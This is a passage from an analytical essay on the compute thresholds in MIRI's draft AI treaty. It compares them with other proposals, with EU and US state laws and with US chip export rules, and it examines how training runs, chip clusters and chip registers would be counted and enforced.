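How to count operations in different number formats is harder to settle. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. If the parties converted everything to 16-bit equivalents by bit length, a developer could halve a run's official size by switching to 8 bits. MIRI's rule prevents this by using whichever count is higher, 16-bit equivalents or plain operations. A run of 1.6 × 10^24 8-bit operations therefore counts in full and breaks the limit. A run of 8 × 10^23 32-bit operations also breaks it if each one equals two 16-bit operations, but Article II gives no conversion rate.

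Under this rule, a low-precision operation still counts as a full operation, and a high-precision operation counts as more than one. The estimates of how long a hidden training run would take depend on the same rule, since they assume 8-bit operations and count each as one.

Miotti's cap counts only 32-bit operations, so read literally, it would hardly apply to today's large training runs, which do most of their calculations in 16 or 8 bits. California's law on frontier AI avoids this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations", which also covers chips that calculate in whole numbers.

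### Why MIRI chose its numbers

The ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025. Renting the chips for a 10^24 FLOP run cost about a million dollars. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It therefore sets the limit below the training compute of the largest existing models, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The margin allows for better methods in the one or two years MIRI expects before an agreement takes effect. MIRI calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods and data available by then.

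A drafter with a different aim might choose a different threshold. For example, MIRI notes that someone worried about unemployment might want to stop any new model from being more capable than existing ones. MIRI would accept somewhat more capable models if it knew where the danger began, but since it doesn't, it also recommends keeping capabilities below the current frontier.

MIRI acknowledges that a higher limit would be easier to enforce, because larger runs need more conspicuous data centres, but says it gave this consideration little weight. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from the available research that satellites reliably find only data centres with around 10,000 H100s or more. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, so MIRI's ban applies to some runs at sites that satellites could miss.

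The 10^23 FLOP limit is mainly for existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so an agreement can't realistically prevent their use, but it can prevent large modifications. The draft also treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. Otherwise a developer could take an old frontier model, call the next stage a continuation of its pre-training, and add almost 10^24 FLOP of training.

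Article IV goes further than this purpose requires, since it prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, even on a new model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a small model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and then spends 1.5 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. The total is about a quarter of the main limit, but the second stage is illegal. A developer who spent 9 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training alone could get approval. Legality can therefore depend on the boundary between the stages, which is set by when "task- or domain-specific adaptation" begins. Developers increasingly mix task- and domain-specific material into the later part of pre-training, so two honest inspectors could place the boundary differently.

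Monitoring starts at training runs of 10^22 FLOP, which take about a week on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models trained at that scale had so far appeared harmless. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also let the technical body see whether models were improving despite the restrictions on research.

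### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that four contain numerical thresholds. The four include Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The table also includes Miotti's 2023 treaty, which Koopmanschap and Barten omit in favour of the 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote.

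| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence, monitoring or regulation above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 edition | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues presents 10^25 FLOP as a firmer limit than their own paper does. They mention the figure as an example from regulatory proposals and describe it as an initial ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny". Their plan is meant to stop runs above some threshold, and Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the entry may reflect what the team had in mind. But the earlier paper does not make a worked-out case for a ban at 10^25 FLOP.

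The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first table used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times MIRI's limit, yet it would not even need a licence under the thresholds listed for Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*. These authors broadly agree on what to prevent, but disagree about how close existing methods are to causing it and how much useful AI to give up as a safety margin.

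According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a new licence when a post-training modification increases a model's capabilities, however little computation it took. This covers effective modifications that use too little computation to reach MIRI's FLOP limit. But the developer has to measure capability to know whether it needs a new licence, and a FLOP limit is meant to avoid that measurement.

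### Thresholds in law

Existing laws use training compute for the milder purpose of deciding which models to regulate more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) describes the legislator's task as identifying the most dangerous models, which therefore deserve regulators' attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It may still train and sell the model, and it may present evidence that the presumption is wrong.

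California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mainly requires them to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and its heaviest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

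A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls below all three of these thresholds, although MIRI's draft would prohibit it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use a lower figure, treating 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers above that line must meet documentation and copyright requirements.

Under the same Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty-one times MIRI's limit on post-training. If the company can't find out how much compute the original model was trained with, it uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

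A proportional threshold suits the Commission's purpose of deciding which company is responsible for the paperwork, since a company that adds a small amount of training to a huge model has not really made a new one. The same rule would work badly in a ban because it would allow the most further training on the largest models. MIRI's fixed threshold allows the same amount for every model.

### Several runs, one model

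MIRI's draft applies its limits to training runs, and Articles II and IV contain no rule for adding together the compute of separate runs. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* counts all the computation that went into the finished model, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and anything else that could have affected the result. If an AI model produced some of the input, the computation behind that input counts too, and so on back to a point where a person significantly changed the material. An earlier computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

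The two approaches count compute differently when a developer combines several runs. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, makes two copies, trains one on mathematics and the other on programming with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, and averages their weights. Under MIRI's draft, these are three permitted runs, and the averaging is probably not a training run because it involves no search or learning. Under Aguirre's definition, the merged model's total is 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. With enough copies, that total would exceed 10^24 FLOP even if no single run came near it.

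The EU counts training compute cumulatively, and California's act adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. These laws only assign duties, but their rules on this point are firmer than the one MIRI wrote for a ban.

The gap in MIRI's draft is smaller in practice than in the text. Each of the three runs exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would know about it in advance and could refuse it. A developer could avoid the inspectors with a hundred unreported runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, but these would take about two years on 16 H100s, and the monitors would notice the activity on a larger cluster. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. Still, a refusal would depend on the inspectors' judgement, and a government that wanted the run approved could point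 out that no article forbids it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware, designed by James Petrie and others, that could do the adding automatically. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into that result. Someone could then trace a finished model's receipts back to its random starting weights and sum them. Developers could not evade this count by splitting a run, as they can with simple caps on individual chips. The hardware does not exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to take several years to develop.

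Failed runs raise the opposite problem, because they use computation that is not in the final model. If a run goes wrong after 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the developer starts again from random weights, the second attempt counts as a new run with a new allowance under MIRI's draft. The receipts would also leave out the first attempt, because none of its results survive in the final weights. Aguirre's definition might include it, since the developers probably learned from the failure which settings to avoid. But if an engineer read the logs and rewrote the settings by hand, that might count as the human change at which the tracing stops.

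Leaving out a run that truly failed makes sense, since its discarded weights add nothing to the model's abilities. A developer could call a run failed and secretly continue from its weights, but receipts would reveal this. MIRI's draft makes one partial exception by counting a large search for the best training settings as a training run if the search updates parameters. Under that wording, unsuccessful trials within such a search count towards the limit, although an unsuccessful run outside it does not count towards the next run.

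### Data from other models

Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, because there are no corrections to calculate. Generating a trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them takes another 4.2 × 10^22.

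The draft by Scher and colleagues counts only the second figure, because writing the text was inference. The EU's AI Act expressly includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute, so the same model's total under the Act is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre's definition also includes the training of the model that wrote the text, which brings the total to about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If MIRI's draft adopted his method of counting without changing its threshold for the ban, this 7-billion-parameter model would exceed it.

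Aguirre's rule reflects how capability passes from one model to another, but few developers could apply it. The public internet now contains a lot of chatbot text, usually unlabeled. A small company that trained on web pages would have to count a share of the compute behind every large model whose output those pages included, and it could not calculate that share. The EU's wording is easier to follow, at least when the developer generated the data itself and has the records.

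Under MIRI's definition, the compute used to generate text in reinforcement learning oddly may or may not count as training, depending on how the developer organises the work. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and the program then adjusts the weights in favour of the successful ones. The draft defines reinforcement learning as part of a training run, so generating the attempts presumably counts. Generating a trillion tokens of attempts with the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore exceed the post-training limit before any weights were adjusted. But if the developer generated the same attempts in a separate job, saved the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them a month later, the generation would count as inference and would not count toward the limit.

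Distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, is the most serious version of the problem because its purpose is to pass on capability. A billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of a frontier model's answers would count as 6 × 10^21 FLOP under MIRI's accounting, which is below every limit, so nobody would need to report it. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors see the training data and may allow only whitelisted techniques, so they could refuse a distillation run, but no article, read together with the FLOP count, requires them to refuse.

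New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models produced by distilling a frontier model, if the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This test depends on the method and on the larger model's status, so a small model can be covered even if its training used few operations. The cost floor spares students and small firms, but it would be far too high for MIRI's purposes, because a training run at the threshold of MIRI's outright ban costs about $1 million.

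### Capability from longer answers

A developer can also make a model more capable without training it, by using more computation for each answer. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, or makes a hundred attempts and picks the best, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems that it otherwise could not. MIRI's draft counts none of this computation as training, because the weights stay the same.

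The draft regulates inference only indirectly. The technical body may limit how fast chips in monitored data centres operate, to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. The commentary on the research restrictions also lists better inference algorithms among the advances to prevent. But a company that already knows how to make its model reason for longer is still allowed to use more compute to do so. MIRI admits that the effect of inference computation on performance is uncertain. Miotti mentions new prompting techniques as one reason to lower his thresholds over time, but this would happen only after someone has found the technique.

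According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre would limit inference directly, with a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s alongside the limit on training and a licence required from 10^18 FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* also describes chips that run a model only for a metered amount of computation before they need new permission. A speed limit makes sense because inference has no natural end at which to total the operations. At 10^20 FLOP/s, though, the 70-billion-parameter model could produce about 700 million tokens a second. The cap would stop a single enormous system but leave plenty of room for long reasoning by models of today's size.

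### From a filter to a ban

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected to the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B, outperformed a year later. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B, so MIRI's limits would have prohibited Falcon but let inspectors approve Llama, even though Llama performed better.

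Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it is the best available initial filter because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and evaluations would then help decide what its developer must do. They warn against using compute alone to make that decision.

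This answers Hooker's criticism fairly well where a threshold only triggers duties. If Falcon exceeds the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing and can then continue. The filter can still miss a dangerous small model, but a regulator can add other criteria to cover it.

A ban loses most of that defence, because the models it prohibits are never trained and so can't be examined more closely. MIRI's monitored band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, works as a filter in Heim and Koessler's sense, since inspectors examine the run and can stop it. At 10^24 FLOP, the number of operations alone determines whether a run is banned, apart from exemptions that the technical body may grant, and Heim and Koessler advise against using compute this way. A ban needs a closer link between compute and danger than a filter does, and MIRI's list of the advantages of compute doesn't establish one. MIRI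 adapted the list from a 2025 report by Erben and colleagues on the EU's AI Act, where crossing the threshold leads to duties, not a ban. Most of the list concerns how easily people can measure and verify compute, which helps a ban and a filter equally.

Al Ramiah and colleagues try to repair the link by reversing the order of the two tests. Their plan would use compute to decide which runs to stop, and evaluations to adjust the compute threshold. If a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed, the threshold would come down. They do not want evaluations to be the main trigger because tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. The proposal would keep a ban up to date as training methods improve, but the developer of a harmless large model would still have no chance to argue for an exemption. The proposal also leaves open which tests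 to use.

MIRI's better answer to the Falcon example is that its agreement would also restrict research. Llama 3 8B beat Falcon thanks to another year of work on data and methods. If the parties stopped such work, training compute should predict capability better than it does now. This is plausible, but existing methods already vary in quality. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that many techniques for improving a finished model were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Known techniques would remain available under a research ban, so models trained with the same compute would still differ considerably in capability.

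MIRI defends the ban as a precaution. It compares the world to a driver in fog who should brake because he knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. On this view, the threshold can be justified even if most of the models it stops are not dangerous, because losing some useful models is better than risking everything by allowing a dangerous one. MIRI itself did not consider any of the 50 to 100 models initially above the 10^24 FLOP threshold dangerous in the relevant sense.

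The argument is coherent if one accepts that there is a cliff. It requires only that very large runs are more dangerous than small ones and that nobody can check them in time, so compute need not be a good measure of risk. But it gives little help in choosing the number. Someone who accepts all of MIRI's reasoning about uncertainty but thinks the cliff is further away could still write 10^27 into the treaty, the number Aguirre uses.

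## Chips and chip clusters

From outside a data centre, observers can detect only the electricity a training run uses and the heat it gives off, and the run's product is a file. Drafters who want to limit training therefore also regulate the chips used for it. Chips have serial numbers and sales records, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Very few companies supply them. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them.

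An agreement could cover data centres instead of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose monitoring both, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable because secret data centres may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, although this would be easier still and new chips would far outnumber old ones within a few years. Their reason is that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In theory, 100,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

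### Where AI chips end and other chips begin

MIRI's draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". It names graphics processors (GPUs), tensor processing units (TPUs, which Google designs) and neural processing units (NPUs), which manufacturers now build into phones and laptops. Defining chips by purpose suits GPUs poorly, because gaming cards render images using much the same multiplications that neural networks need, and hobbyists train small models on them. The draft also allows for hardware designed for another purpose that can be effectively repurposed for AI, and leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

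The draft treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are made with processes at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation of about 2011. Read literally, this definition excludes chips made with older processes, no matter how many there are. This gap is small, because such chips are slow and use a lot of power for the work they do.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and they try not to depend on one. Their commentary requires monitoring for any chips that an operator could configure to train or run AI, once their combined capacity passes a size limit. A phone's neural processor is exempt because it is so small, whatever its purpose. But under the article itself, only "AI chips" count towards the limit. The owner of a hall full of ordinary server processors could therefore accept the limit and still argue that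 none of the hardware counts towards it.

For now, inspectors could recognise most AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But Scher and colleagues expect designs to change, and they acknowledge that inspectors can tell little about what a chip can do from its outward appearance.

US export rules handle the same uncertainty by presuming that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips when a designer without government approval orders them. The factory must treat them as controlled unless it can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule reduced the ways to rebut this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption puts the burden of proof on companies that know the design. A treaty could copy this approach, but the United States and China would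 first have to agree on who approves designers.

### A common unit for speed

To add up different chips, the draft uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from the US export rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it processes. MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the formula doubles it because each step contains one multiplication and one addition. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many steps, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays the same. A seller therefore can't make the H100 look slower by quoting its speed in another format.

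The formula uses only "non-sparse" speeds. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high by assuming that half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

MIRI's draft defines one H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824. NVIDIA's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and its RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of 5,285, or about 0.33. The unit is based on the SXM version of the H100, which fits into special servers. The version on an ordinary plug-in card is about a quarter slower, so it counts as less than one H100-equivalent.

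Scher and colleagues chose speed as the main measure because they consider it more important for training than memory or other properties. Speed is also easy to declare, since an official needs only a data sheet and a count of the chips. The share of peak speed an operator achieves depends on software and skill, which no register could record.

### The covered chip cluster

MIRI's draft attaches most of its hardware duties to covered chip clusters. A set of AI chips qualifies if its combined speed or combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Those thresholds are a TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory, at 80 GB per H100. Only memory attached to the AI chips counts.

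The table applies both limits to chips in a single building.

| Chips | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (two eight-chip servers) | 16.0 | 1,280 | No, exactly at both limits |
| 24 H100s (three eight-chip servers) | 24.0 | 1,920 | Yes, on both |
| 10 H200s | 10.0 | 1,410 | Yes, on memory |
| 8 AMD MI325Xs (one server) | 10.5 | 2,048 | Yes, on memory |
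| 14 H20s | 2.1 | 1,344 | Yes, on memory |
| 32 TPU v6e chips | 29.7 | 1,024 | Yes, on speed |
| 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards | 16.0 (slightly over) | 1,152 | Yes, on speed |

The three H100 servers and the 32 TPUs are among the draft's own examples, along with every supercomputer.

The H200 is a later NVIDIA chip that is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, 141 GB according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. A cluster of nine H200s has 1,269 GB and falls outside the definition. Adding a tenth puts the cluster over the memory limit, though its speed is still less than two thirds of the permitted maximum.

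Introl gives the H200 a speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second and a TPP of 15,832. This is slightly more than the draft's figure for the H100, although the two chips have the same processor. An official who also used 989.5 for the H100 would find that 16 of them exceed the speed limit by 0.05 per cent. Two eight-chip servers are an ordinary purchase for a university department, so this rounding would affect real owners. An annex could avoid the problem by listing an agreed value for each chip model.

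Another version of the text defines a covered cluster by speed alone, with no memory limit. It is a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft also rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations a second, which raises the speed limit to a TPP of 253,440. Even the longer paper by Scher and colleagues leaves out memory when it restates the definition in an appendix on finding chips.

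The difference is large for the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for China with a low computing speed and 96 GB of memory. An owner could keep up to 107 of them without monitoring under the website's definition, but only 13 under the paper's.

Memory limits the size of the model that a cluster can handle. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 671 GB at one byte each, so 1,280 GB is enough to run it. Training takes far more memory, because the program also has to store corrections and running averages for every weight. At 16 bytes per weight, a common figure, 1,280 GB can train a model with about 80 billion weights. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder for developers to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. Scher and Thiergart also worry about this possibility, because it makes small sites harder to exempt safely.

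The memory limit also covers some hardware that is of little use for training. Fourteen H20s are about as fast as two H100s and would need some 16 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but under the draft they must be in a declared facility. Manufacturers keep adding memory to each generation of chips, mainly to run large models faster. The limit already applies to a single server with eight MI325Xs, and if it stays at 1,280 GB, it will apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips.

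### When chips count as one cluster

Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, linked at more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or networked to work on a task together.

The co-location test is the simplest for inspectors, who don't need to know how the chips are connected. Seventeen H100s in unopened boxes in a warehouse count as a covered cluster. If "physically co-located" means in the same building, as the example with three servers suggests, 48 RTX 4090s on a wholesaler's shelves or in the bedrooms of a large student residence also count. The draft has no ownership test that would exclude the students, even though each owns only one card and they have no common project.

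Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so that ordinary people would not exceed it. But the draft applies the limit to the total bandwidth between all the machines. If 48 gamers in separate houses each have a one-gigabit connection, the total is 48 gigabits per second, and their machines literally count as a networked cluster even though they have never exchanged any data. The drafters surely did not intend this, and they could fix it by applying the limit to each link or by counting only links that the owners have set up to network their machines together.

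The test of joint work covers chips that are far apart and have slow connections but contribute to one calculation. Of the three tests, it is the closest to what the drafters care about, but also the hardest to check, because an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing.

The article's opening words also cause a problem because they cover "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limits, and the chips in a set need not be connected. All the gaming cards in Ohio, for example, are a set. The commentary refers to interconnected chips, so the three tests were presumably meant to apply to both sets and clusters. A final text would have to make that explicit, because a government looking for a pretext could otherwise find a covered cluster in any town.

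### Why sixteen

The number connects the hardware limit to the limits on training. Scher and colleagues call 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed a realistic but optimistic assumption. The doubling from 8-bit arithmetic and the halving cancel out:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that rate, 16 H100s reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. The hardware limit therefore helps enforce the ban but not the reporting rule.

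The two-year figure depends on the number format. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about four times their 16-bit speed. A set of such chips with a TPP of 253,184 would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year, because the draft counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits it uses. A developer might not be able to train an equally good model this way, because 4-bit numbers are very imprecise.

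Cost was another consideration in setting the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues note that nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. A much lower limit would be impractical because small sites are much harder for authorities to find than large ones.

A lower limit is still possible. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that its limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe, and the paper mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. Eight would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But a single standard H100 server would then be exactly at the limit, and many more companies and university departments would have to stop keeping their own machines on site.

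### How US export rules have defined chips

The United States has had a legal definition of advanced AI chips since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted their sale to China. The rule created one category for chips, 3A090, and another for computers containing them, 4A090 (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022). A chip belonged in 3A090 if its speed multiplied by its bit length was at least 4,800, in effect a TPP of 4,800, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds, with 4,992 and exactly 600.

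The second condition was meant for chips that work well in large groups, but NVIDIA could easily avoid it by lowering a chip's connection speed. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. When the H100 reached the market, NVIDIA made the H800, with the speed reduced from 900 to 400. Both calculated as fast as the originals in the formats that matter for AI, and NVIDIA could sell both in China without a licence.

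The slower connections inconvenienced Chinese developers but did not stop them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in a run about three times MIRI's limit.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier test. A total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 needed one. A slower chip was also covered if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without the density threshold, a designer could have avoided the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones for the customer to recombine. A second paragraph of the rule covered somewhat weaker chips.

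Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also describes a "gray zone" of chips that fall below the new density threshold but still defeat the rule's purpose. Companies might have to notify the government before exporting these chips, and the government could restrict them later. After the A800, regulators evidently expected another chip like it. The H20 was such a chip, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400 in the second paragraph. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, this time because of its memory bandwidth and connection speed.

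The latest rules use several of these measures together. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export chips from the United States to China, provided the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit equals 1.33 H100-equivalents, more than four times the level at which controls begin. The bureau evidently chose this limit with particular products in mind, since the rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples and Introl puts the MI325X's TPP at 20,800, 1 per cent below the limit.

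Exporters also have to certify that their shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number they have sold for use in the United States. Before export, an independent laboratory has to test samples from each shipment to confirm their specifications. A treaty could use such tests too, since relying on data sheets means trusting the manufacturer. But the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts only laboratories with headquarters in the United States, and China would be unlikely to accept that condition in an agreement between equals.

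Another rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, restricts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, 47 times the size of MIRI's covered cluster. Only computing power provided to the restricted company counts, so a data centre with 100,000 chips may rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. Chips already installed can come under the rule later if their use changes.

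This rule needs its own test for when separate sites count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule counts digitally linked data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data. This approach resembles MIRI's test of joint work. It avoids the difficulty with the 48 gamers, but leaves more room for dispute when two sites share only some of their tasks.

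The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule still legally relies on the 3A090 and 4A090 categories from 2022. The White House's preferred name for AI therefore doesn't change the rule's scope, which follows those technical categories.

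MIRI's draft is less vulnerable to designs like the A800. Export rules apply a threshold to each chip, so a designer can aim just below it. The draft instead limits the total across chips, so halving a chip's speed only lets the customer own twice as many. Slower connections would make no difference either, since 17 H800s in a room exceed 16 H100-equivalents just as 17 H100s do. A designer could still make each unit of TPP more useful, for example with faster memory that keeps the processor busy more of the time. The draft's restrictions on research into more efficient AI chips are meant to limit this.

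Connection speed may be more useful as a condition that inspectors impose than as part of a definition. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside, fast enough to send out text but too slow for the chips to participate efficiently in a larger training run. MIRI's draft would let its technical body order such restrictions at declared sites. Inspectors would set the speed and could check the cables, whereas in 2022 the US government set a threshold and left NVIDIA to choose a speed below it.

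### Registering, moving and destroying chips

Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each party must find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, connections, and any serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. These duties apply to companies' clusters as well as the state's own, including those at sensitive sites.

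Chips can remain privately owned. A large data centre can stay where it is if inspectors can monitor it. The owner of a small cluster may have to move the chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Under the appendix on finding chips, sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can be converted and clusters below 1,000 must move, but no general rule covers those in between.

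The deadline looks tight. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate the large sites within days or weeks, but say that moving the chips could take longer because some facilities may need new buildings. They mention a staged alternative in which parties declare sites and centralise their chips in order of size, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would give a government more time to hide chips at the smaller sites, which are already easier to conceal.

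The draft forbids parties to break up or reassign chips to escape the definition. A company with three eight-chip servers can't avoid registration by sending one of them to another town. The draft has no equally clear rule for a developer who divides a training run, so its hardware definition is stronger on this point.

Inspectors can compare the register with several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and server companies. Once they accept a first count, simple bookkeeping does much of the rest:

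chips now = chips before + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

Suppose a facility declares 10,000 H100s, receives 500, sends 200 elsewhere and destroys 100 under supervision. It should then have 10,200. If inspectors count 10,180, the missing 20 are enough for a covered cluster, though they are only 0.2 per cent of the stock. Inspectors can account for chips this precisely, unlike a powder or a liquid, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers that can be checked one by one.

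Chip accounting depends on counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Hardware faults are common in large data centres. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. Many such chips work again after a restart or repair, so an operator who could report them as scrap without inspection would soon have enough for several secret clusters.

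The owner has to destroy chips by an approved method with observers present, and a certificate then goes to the technical body. An annex would specify the methods. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission, since a chip with a processor that has failed may still have usable memory. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand them in.

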